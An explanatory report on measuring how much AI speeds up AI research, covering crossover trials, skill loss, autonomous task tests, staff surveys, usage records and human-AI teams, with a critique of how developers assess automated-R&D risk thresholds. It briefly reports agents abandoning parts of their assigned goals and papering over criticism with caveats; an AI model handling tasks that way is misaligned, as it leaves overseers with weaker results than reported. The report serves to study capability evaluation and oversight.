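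A trial that finishes after release can still be useful. The organiser of the Active Site trial argues that a developer can tighten the safeguards on a released model if a later trial reveals a problem, and therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, instead of one for every release. Late trials work less well when the danger is faster AI research, because taking a model away from a company's researchers doesn't undo the discoveries they have already made with it.

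## How do learning and changing work habits affect the result?

Participants have time to change during a trial that lasts for weeks, even if the developer keeps the model fixed. They get better at using AI, lose practice at working without it, and start to choose different work. Some of these changes make AI look less useful than it is, and others more useful.

### Did inexperience slow METR's programmers down?

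New users usually gain less from a tool than experienced ones, so a trial that gives people an unfamiliar tool tends to understate its value. In METR's first trial, 56% of the programmers had never used Cursor, their main AI tool. Simon Willison, a software developer, suggested on his blog that the programmers' slowdown with AI mainly reflected a steep learning curve. He pointed out that one of the people who gained most from AI also had the most experience with Cursor.

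Becker and colleagues looked for an effect of learning in three ways. First, they compared programmers who had used Cursor before the trial with those who hadn't, and found that AI slowed both groups about equally. Second, they left out each programmer's first AI tasks (up to eight), which should have gone worst if people were still learning the basics, but the slowdown barely changed. Third, they grouped the tasks by how many hours the programmer had spent with Cursor by then. More practice made no clear difference up to 50 hours, but beyond that, AI cut the time tasks took by roughly 25%.

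But only one programmer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. After the paper came out, a second told the team that they had misreported their experience and had used it for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this second programmer down, and including their tasks lowers the estimated gain for the most experienced group from 25% to about zero.

One participant, who maintains the large JavaScript project jsdom, described his experience on his website, domenic.me. He did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. He had little experience with agents because his employer, Google, bars staff from most outside coding tools. Even so, he doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown. He found Cursor's agent easy to learn after METR's short training. He blames the slowdown on the agent's errors and its failure to follow the style of a million lines of existing code.

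He also gives a reason why longer practice might matter. He wrote no standing instructions for the agent and built no extra tools for it because nine tasks were too few to justify the effort. He thinks it might be worthwhile if he could use agents in his day job. He also worked on one task at a time, but would now run all nine in parallel and review one agent's code while the others worked.

So a lack of basic skills probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Two people are too few to tell whether several hundred hours of practice would have reversed it.

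People don't necessarily explore a tool just because they have more time with it. In Active Site's eight-week biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, according to the organiser's essay for METR, although the AI models might have helped them troubleshoot from photographs. The organiser says more data is needed to know whether images help.

Frontier researchers already use AI every day, so they should need less time to learn the basics. But to get the most from a new model, they may need habits they haven't formed yet, such as handing over a three-day job instead of a one-hour one. A trial in the first weeks after the model is trained would probably still understate what they can gain.

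### What people carry from one project to the next

In a crossover trial, anything participants learn in the first project can affect the second. Suppose half of them have AI first, and it helps them write data-cleaning scripts that they reuse in their second project. That project then takes them eight days without AI instead of ten. The other half, who work without AI first, still need ten days, so the average without AI is nine. If projects with AI take six days, the measured saving is three days, although the true saving is four.

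Ordinary learning distorts the result less. If everyone finishes their second project two days faster, whichever order they work in, both averages fall by one day and the difference between them stays at four days.

Carry-over can also exaggerate AI's benefit. If Ana gets used to AI in her first project and then takes 12 days to finish the next one without it, the average without AI rises to 11 days and the measured saving rises to five days.

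Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found signs of this after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, they randomly gave some of 354 participants GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then took it away without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

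That experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they tested everyone before giving anyone AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

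The control group had also just practised by hand, so the gap may reflect missed practice rather than damage to an existing skill. Participants were paid the same however many problems they solved, whereas Ana presumably wants her experiment to work. The results make carry-over plausible in a research trial but don't show how large it would be.

Medical researchers often put a gap between the two periods so that a drug can leave the body. A gap might restore Ana's patience, but she would still have the script. The experimenters could forbid people to reuse code, but people would still remember their ideas. They could also compare only the first projects, which no earlier project has affected, but they would lose half the data and could no longer compare each person with herself.

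METR's first trial had a related weakness, because programmers chose the order of their tasks after the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. If they did the tasks without AI when they had the most energy, AI would look less helpful than it was. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out.

### Getting out of practice

Frontier researchers have used AI for far longer than 15 minutes. METR (2026) quotes a programmer who compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

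Suppose Ana's experiment took 10 days before she ever used AI. Without AI it would now take her 12, because she is out of practice, and with AI it takes 6. A trial would measure a speed-up of 2, although AI has made her only about 1.7 times as fast as she used to be. The higher figure is right if the company wants to know what it would lose, at least at first, by taking AI away. But Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress refers to a world without significant AI contributions, and the higher figure overstates the uplift compared with that world. The problem mostly disappears if the control arm keeps the previous model, since nobody has to return to working without AI.

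Nobody seems to have measured how much worse AI researchers have become at working without AI. The closest randomised evidence concerns programmers who were learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

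According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in the AI group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in the three patterns where people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. But people chose how to use the AI, so the patterns may not have caused the difference in scores, and with about 26 people in total, each pattern included only a few.

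*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) reports a larger crossover experiment, with 69 students, researchers and professional developers, that also found a gap between finishing code and understanding it. With AI, the median completeness of their work more than doubled, but the median score on questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. In a trial of longer projects, a control researcher could lose days fixing AI-written code from an earlier project, which would make AI look more useful.

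Easy access to AI may make the problem worse. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when it cost them less. Those who asked for it did worse once it was removed, though they may have asked because they were already struggling. Frontier researchers can use hundreds of dollars of AI a day at their employer's expense, so they have little financial reason to practise without it.

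Experts' skills may suffer less from AI use, however. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Practice that looked more AI-assisted was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. Frontier researchers may be more like the elite group, though the comparison was not randomised. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in many controlled experiments, people's unaided ability stays flat or falls after they use AI, and that the effect depends heavily on how they interact with it. The paper does not claim that AI is already harming learning on a large scale.

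### Knowing which arm you are in

Participants' expectations of AI can bias the result in either direction. Several programmers told Becker and colleagues that being in an experiment led them to overuse AI, which would make AI look worse. Programmers who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally, though the difference wasn't clear enough to rely on.

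A researcher assigned to work without AI may give up on a hard problem sooner if she expects to be slow, which makes AI look better. Or she may work unusually hard to prove that she can manage alone, which makes AI look worse. Screen recording can also affect effort. The jsdom maintainer wrote that it kept him from getting distracted. This may have helped him most on the tasks without AI, because working with AI involves waits that interrupt concentration. Another programmer told Becker and colleagues that he spent such waits on Twitter.

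Paskov and colleagues note that experimenters must decide whether behaviour driven by expectations distorts the result or is part of how people really use AI. If Ana tries bolder experiments because she trusts the model, she will presumably do the same after the trial, so her employer should count the effect. Her employer should exclude any extra effort she makes only because someone is recording her, since that effort will end with the trial.

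### When AI changes the choice of work

With AI, people also choose different work. Alimena argues that AI could let scientists test speculative ideas they would otherwise abandon as too costly, without making projects any shorter. Economists call this substitution. It can make time saved on a fixed list of tasks a poor measure of the value gained.

Suppose Ana has 40 working days and two kinds of project to choose from, and the company can score what each is worth.

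| Project | Days without AI | Days with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an odd training result | 10 | 8 | 10 points |
| Building a research tool | 20 | 4 | 8 points |

Without AI, a researcher can produce the most value by explaining four odd results, worth 40 points in total. With AI, she can double that to 80 points by building ten tools instead.

In a trial of her old work, the researcher would write four explanations in 32 days instead of 40, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. In a trial of her new work, she would build ten tools in 40 days instead of 200, a fivefold speed-up. The fivefold figure overstates her gain, because without AI she would never have spent 200 days building tools.

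The true gain lies between these two figures if Ana always picks the most valuable work open to her and each project keeps its value. Either condition could fail, because the tenth tool is probably worth less than the first, and Ana might build tools because AI makes them easy rather than because anyone needs them. If the tools were worth only three points each, the value of her work would fall from 40 points to 30, while a trial of her new work would still show a fivefold speed-up.

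Both errors could affect METR's second trial. Some programmers shifted to work that suited AI, which could make the gain in value look larger than it was. Others held back tasks from the trial, which would make the gain look smaller.

### Today's gain and next year's gain

A trial can estimate what people gain from a model today or what they will gain after months of practice and with better tools. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers often conflate the two. Safety decisions usually depend on the later gain, because people keep using a model after its release. Most trials, however, measure the earlier one.

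Suppose an experiment that takes Ana ten days without a new model takes eight in her first month with it, six after she has learned to delegate well, and five once colleagues have built software around it. Her uplift rises from 1.25 to 1.7 and then to 2, although the model hasn't changed. METR's essay on the biology trial notes that outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

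Frontier researchers probably have months rather than years to adapt to a model, because they soon move to a newer one. Their habits and software will often carry over, so part of the gain that comes after one trial will appear in the next model's trial. Repeating a trial with the same people after six months wouldn't isolate the effect of practice, since the tools and the control group's skills would have changed too.

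### Training, run-in periods and grouping by experience

Training is the easiest remedy for inexperience. Becker and colleagues gave live lessons, checked that each programmer could direct Cursor and undo its changes, and offered feedback during the trial. A few hours of training can teach the basics but can't replace months of practice. Training may also help people keep their ability to work without AI. Alimena cites a seven-week randomised study of 124 students in which those who used AI in a structured way did better on programming logic than those who used it without guidance. But if a company trains participants more thoroughly than the rest of its staff, the result will overstate how much the others gain from AI.

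In a run-in period, participants use the model before the experimenters start measuring. A two-week run-in would remove some of the slow start, but would use up all the time allowed by Anthropic's 14-day rule. If everyone gets the model during the run-in, the control researchers also get used to it and may carry its ideas into the trial. It is better to assign people to the two arms first and let only the AI arm practise with the new model.

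The control arm may need its own run-in period to get back into practice without AI. If AI normally doubles their output, 33 control researchers working without it for two extra weeks would lose 33 researcher-weeks of normal output. Two weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of a year of working with agents.

Experimenters can also group participants by experience and randomise within each group, as some of the experts suggested to Paskov and colleagues. This keeps one arm from getting most of the skilled AI users by chance, which is a real risk in a trial of 66 people. It doesn't remove the slow start or restore lost skills. A company also can't treat the difference between experienced and inexperienced users as the effect of practice, because people who gain a lot from AI are more likely to keep using it. Usage logs would give a developer a better record of experience than METR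 had, since one programmer's mistaken self-report changed METR's result for the users with the most AI experience.

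## What do developers measure instead?

Developers have three main substitutes for an uplift trial with their own researchers: tests in which an AI system works alone, staff surveys, and records of how staff use AI. Anthropic has used all three. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It judged that the model was much less capable than its researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The card's evidence includes the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, an internal test called CoBench, several measures of acceleration and outside testing by METR, but no uplift trial of AI research.

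### Tests of AI working alone

In an autonomous task test, an AI system does an assigned task without human help and gets a score for the result. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six research tasks, including speeding up low-level code, forecasting a time series, training a small language model and writing a compiler.

In the language-model task, the AI starts with a working program that trains a small model on an ordinary processor, and tries to make the program faster without breaking it. The score is the speed-up, so cutting an hour to 15 minutes scores four. Anthropic treated a score of four as equal to four to eight hours of an expert's work. Claude Opus 4.5 was well past that mark in November 2025. Higher scores still show progress, but a model that scores 40 can't necessarily do ten times as much of Ana's job as one that scores four.

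Google DeepMind has used METR's RE-Bench tasks in its safety testing of Gemini models. One task asks the AI to shorten the running time of a script that adapts a language model to new data. The starting script scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1:

score = ln(T_start / T_AI) / ln(T_start / T_expert)

T is the running time of each version. If the starting script takes 100 minutes and the expert's takes 25, an AI version that takes 50 minutes scores 0.5, because the AI halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. An AI system that beats the expert scores above 1. The formula makes different tasks comparable, but each task comes with the problem and the definition of success already chosen, and choosing them is often the hard part of real research.

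In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 20 real research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model received the relevant code and records and had to diagnose what had gone wrong. But the test begins after someone has noticed the problem and gathered the records, and 20 problems can't cover much of what a research organisation does.

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer separate them or show how close they are to a threshold. This can happen quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced research results on one public benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview managed software tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tests can measure.

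Developers could write harder tests, but a short test may still miss what happens on a longer project. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes an automated test in which the model had two hours and one chip to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design better ones. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and on average it beat three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had tried the task.

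Anthropic then asked both models to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. Opus 5 had two attempts, at different effort settings. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. The two models had looked equal over two hours but performed very differently over a day, though three runs are too few for a firm conclusion and Opus 5 was an early version.

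Developers also use automated tests to compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its AI research threshold because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This shortcut is reasonable if the tests rank models correctly and the earlier judgement about Mythos 5 was right, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to the next model.

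Anthropic also tracks how fast its models' overall capabilities improve, since AI-driven research should eventually make the trend steeper. A steeper trend can also have other causes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its earlier trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. To reach that conclusion, the company had to judge what would have happened without AI.

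### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied more on surveying employees as its automated tests became saturated. It surveyed seven people about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 about Claude Opus 4.6, and about 130 answered a poll on Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 respondents reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. The typical estimate in the Mythos Preview poll was about a fourfold increase.

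If only one of the 16 people reported 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the mean by 37 percentage points. The range could reflect real differences, since someone who writes code all day may gain far more than someone who plans experiments. It could also mean that people understood "productivity" differently. For the same reasons, the rise from a 2.5-fold average for Opus 4.6 to about fourfold for Mythos Preview is weak evidence of how much more the later model helped.

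In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers and was therefore very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company based this mainly on the 16 answers to its Opus 4.6 survey because most of its tests for autonomous work were saturated. METR criticized the argument in May 2026 in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

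METR's most serious objection to the survey's design was about the answer options. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had believed it was 45%, Anthropic would have received 16 reassuring answers. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

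The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and according to its opening line, staff's answers would be a main input in "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered it acceptable to tell staff the survey's purpose but thought this framing could make them understate what the model could do.

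Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that these respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure, but warned that people may be more reluctant to suggest a high risk in conversation than in a survey.

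One-sided follow-up can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose three of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and imagined too hard a threshold. Their mistake would have gone unnoticed, because Anthropic asked only the people with worrying answers to reconsider. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with everyone or with a random selection.

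Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review and dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even accurate answers to this question could have missed a large speedup in research. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction, research might speed up enormously. An employee could still truthfully say that the model couldn't replace a junior colleague, who is also expected to exercise some judgement. METR similarly objected to Anthropic's whole argument on the grounds that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration.

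METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. The evidence from public use would not have been available before release. METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review under their pilot arrangement, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

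### Speed, value and the fourfold claim

Better questions would fix some of these problems. METR tried several in the survey where workers estimated that the value of their work had doubled. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked them separately about the speed and the value of their work.

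For one question, people estimated how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as their previous month's. For another, they estimated how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. If Ana answered "two months" or "two copies", that would suggest AI had doubled the value of her work. The median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3 times.

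METR had expected this gap because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, as Ana did when she switched to building tools. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer questions about productivity by thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their estimates too high.

Self-reports of value also have accuracy problems. METR designed two of its value questions to get roughly the same answer, but the answers differed noticeably. It also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work that two of them had produced with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

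METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than people describing their own work. That seems sensible, but managers, like the people they manage, haven't seen the same work done without AI.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has criticized the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* puts the gain at about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Redwood expresses the gain as "serial labor acceleration", which is roughly how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to get the same benefit. It believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

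Redwood calls its number a low-confidence guess, so that number doesn't refute the poll. But the gap between the two estimates is large. A researcher working 4 times as fast would finish a year's work in three months, while one working 1.55 times as fast would need almost eight. Two informed groups can differ this much about a model in daily use because neither estimate comes from a trial with a control arm.

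### Records of how staff use AI

Usage records don't rely on anyone's memory or guesses. In September 2026, OpenAI published detailed records from its research organisation. By mid-August, the organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but not how many researchers the agents could replace. It measures effort, so an agent that spends six hours on a mistaken approach adds six hours to the total. If a better model did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall, even though the researchers would be better off.

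OpenAI also counted experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since its records began in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. If Ana went from six experiments to ten in the same period, no one could tell from these records how much of the increase came from her new agent and how much from extra chips.

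A more informative measure is how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 50 as successes, 20 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rate can rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or fall because they have started delegating harder tasks.

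OpenAI says the records are consistent with a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. But it expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It doesn't convert the records into an estimate of researcher uplift.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if the task is rated AL4 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August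 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

The growth is striking, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the whole job gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising an agent and fixing its mistakes take time.

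The index can also rise without any gain in research. Suppose a team has ten equally large tasks and Claude leads two of them. If the team asks Claude to build three more charts that nobody needs, Claude leads five of 13 tasks, and its share rises from 20% to 38%. Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents, so work that leaves little written trace, such as a conversation in which Ana talks a colleague out of a bad experiment, may count for too little.

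These records show that research work has changed a great deal, as does the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic has also reported. The records would be very useful alongside a trial because they could show whether the control arm really stopped using AI. On their own, they include no estimate of what the same people would have achieved without AI.

### Is infeasibility the reason?

Developers probably use these measures because they take less money and time than a randomised trial. A trial could need 66 researchers and four weeks to detect a doubling of speed, and the result might come too late for the release. METR calls randomised trials very expensive, and describes surveys as cheap and straightforward to run inside an AI company.

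Frequent releases are another reason to use automated tests. Anthropic published at least seven system cards between February and the start of September 2026, and a team can rerun an automated test for each release, even on several versions of a model during training.

These reasons explain why a developer would not run a new trial for every model. They explain less well why not even one such trial seems to have been published, because developers have run uplift trials in biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its usual safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the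 plans.

The table lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It seems to leave out older work, because OpenAI published a biology trial with 100 participants in January 2024. Trials were therefore unusual even in biology, but at least two leading developers had managed to run them.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports two uplift trials as well as automated tests for biology, but for AI research it reports automated tests, a staff survey and observations from internal use. Biology trials are easier in some ways, because the participants can be contractors, the tasks can fit into a few days, and nobody has to take AI away from the company's own researchers. Still, Anthropic clearly had people who knew how to organise a trial before a release.

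The wording of the thresholds explains more of the difference. In biology, developers worry about how much a model helps a person, whereas the question in the Opus 4.6 survey was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. An uplift trial could be misleading on that question, since AI might double a researcher's speed without being able to do her job. Automated tests would therefore have been a reasonable choice even if a trial had been easy to run.

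That argument is weaker now that Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for the pace of progress. Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Opus 5 did not cross the AI research threshold. The model was not close to substituting for its researchers, and Anthropic had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress attributable to AI. A trial would have been relevant to the second reason, though it could not have settled it.

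Saturation is also a reason to doubt that developers simply chose the best tool for the question. Once most of the automated tests could no longer rule out the threshold, Anthropic could have run a small trial, written harder tests or surveyed its staff. Its main evidence was the survey, which was the quickest option and probably the least reliable. METR suggested that uplift trials in several fields could help support Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research.

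The developers explain their choices briefly, and none cites infeasibility as a reason. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may omit "high-effort" methods such as uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That reason doesn't apply to a frontier model such as Mythos Preview. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. That is a good reason to collect internal data, which a trial would also provide.

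OpenAI says that some indicators, such as the amount of code, are fairly easy to gather but hard to interpret, while measures closer to research progress are complex to develop and validate. Convenience therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI's choice of methods, which the company describes as preliminary. Neither company appears to have said publicly that it considered a randomised trial of its researchers and rejected it as impossible.

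Developers may have reasons they haven't given, such as managers' objections or the possibility that a result would trigger costly safeguards. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for evidence about the automation of AI research. It also says that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring that automation.

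The dispute over Mythos Preview gives some idea of what a trial would have cost. Suppose completion times vary as much as in the earlier calculations (s = 1), and the control arm works without AI. If the true speed-up were 4, the number of researchers needed in each arm for an 80% chance of ruling out 1.55 would be:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 4 − ln 1.55)² ≈ 18

The trial would need 36 researchers, 18 per arm, each doing one four-week project. At $2 million a year per researcher, the control arm would lose output worth about $2.1 million if AI made people four times as productive, and about $1 million if it made them 1.55 times as productive. With more variable projects (s = 1.5), the trial would need 40 researchers per arm. The trial would measure only speed. Finding 18 people willing to give up AI for a month might also be harder than paying for the trial. But a company with around a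 thousand researchers could afford one occasionally.

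## Do tests of AI working alone miss gains to human-AI teams?

Suppose an AI agent attempts a large set of research tasks that would each take Ana eight hours by hand, and it succeeds at half of them. In an autonomous task test, it scores 50%. At work, Ana has to check every result before she can use it, and she has to put the failures right. Her average time per task is:

hours per task = c + (1 − p) × h

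Here c is the time she needs to check a result, p is the agent's success rate, and h is the time a failure adds. If the agent scores 50%, she redoes failures from scratch in eight hours, and checking takes one hour, a task takes her 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours on average, so she works 1.6 times as fast as before. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours and she gains nothing, even though the agent's score is the same.

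Failures also differ in how much they cost. A failed attempt may be worthless, or it may need only two hours of repair.

| Agent's score alone | Hours to check | Hours to fix a failure | Ana's hours per task | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 8 | None |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 4 | – | 4 | 2 times |

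An agent that never finishes a task alone can therefore help Ana more than one that always succeeds, if she can check and repair its work quickly. She could skip checking the second agent's work if she knew it was always right, but she usually won't know that.

The formula assumes that Ana delegates every task, but she can save time by delegating selectively. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of one half of the tasks and 10% of the other half, and checking each attempt takes four hours. If she delegates only the tasks it is good at, her average time per task falls from eight hours to 6.4. The formula also assumes that she catches every mistake. If she doesn't, she will later lose some of the time she saved to bugs or false results.

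Partial success is common in real work. OpenAI's agents often needed a person's help to succeed at longer tasks, and without it some of those tasks would presumably have counted as failures.

### Faster research with people in charge

As METR objected to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction.

Suppose choosing a project and judging its results take a tenth of Ana's time, and AI takes over the other nine tenths. She could then direct ten times as many projects. But the model would fail a test of her entire job, because it can't choose the projects. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *When AI builds itself*. It expects acceleration to compound even if Claude never develops good research taste, because people could spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that involves setting the direction.

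Tenfold is an upper limit, though. To reach it, Ana would need ten times as many training runs and ten times as many ideas worth testing. Judging results may also take longer when she hasn't done the work herself. If that doubled the time she spends on each project, from a tenth of the original time to a fifth, the limit would fall to fivefold.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much AI agents can do once people have set the direction. The agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly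 to full-sized models, so a high score on the task did not guarantee a useful method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The agent's papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

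The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical faults. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected such faults to stop them. People stepped in only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

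When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents abandoned ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

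The agent clearly failed this test of full automation, but the result is ambiguous as evidence about a human-AI team. A researcher who checked in on the first evening might have told the agent to keep exploring and use real data, and it might then have done the engineering for her. Or she might have lost days trying to understand its reports, since one reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Kirgis and colleagues did not test people and agents working together, and they acknowledge that AI research might accelerate even if agents can't do open-ended work alone. Two papers are also a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and some members of the research team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

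Agents with poor judgement overall may still improve a person's judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour, and asked its models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5's 51% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so Mythos Preview may well have worse judgement than its users in general. Ana could still save days by asking for its opinion, provided she can tell when to follow it.

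### Review and release

Tests of AI working alone can also make it look more useful than it is. A scored coding task usually ends when the program passes its tests. In a company, someone still has to review the change, fit it into the rest of the code and decide whether it was worth making.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use was associated with 1.46 times as many. Even this lower estimate is uncertain because the company did not assign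 AI at random.

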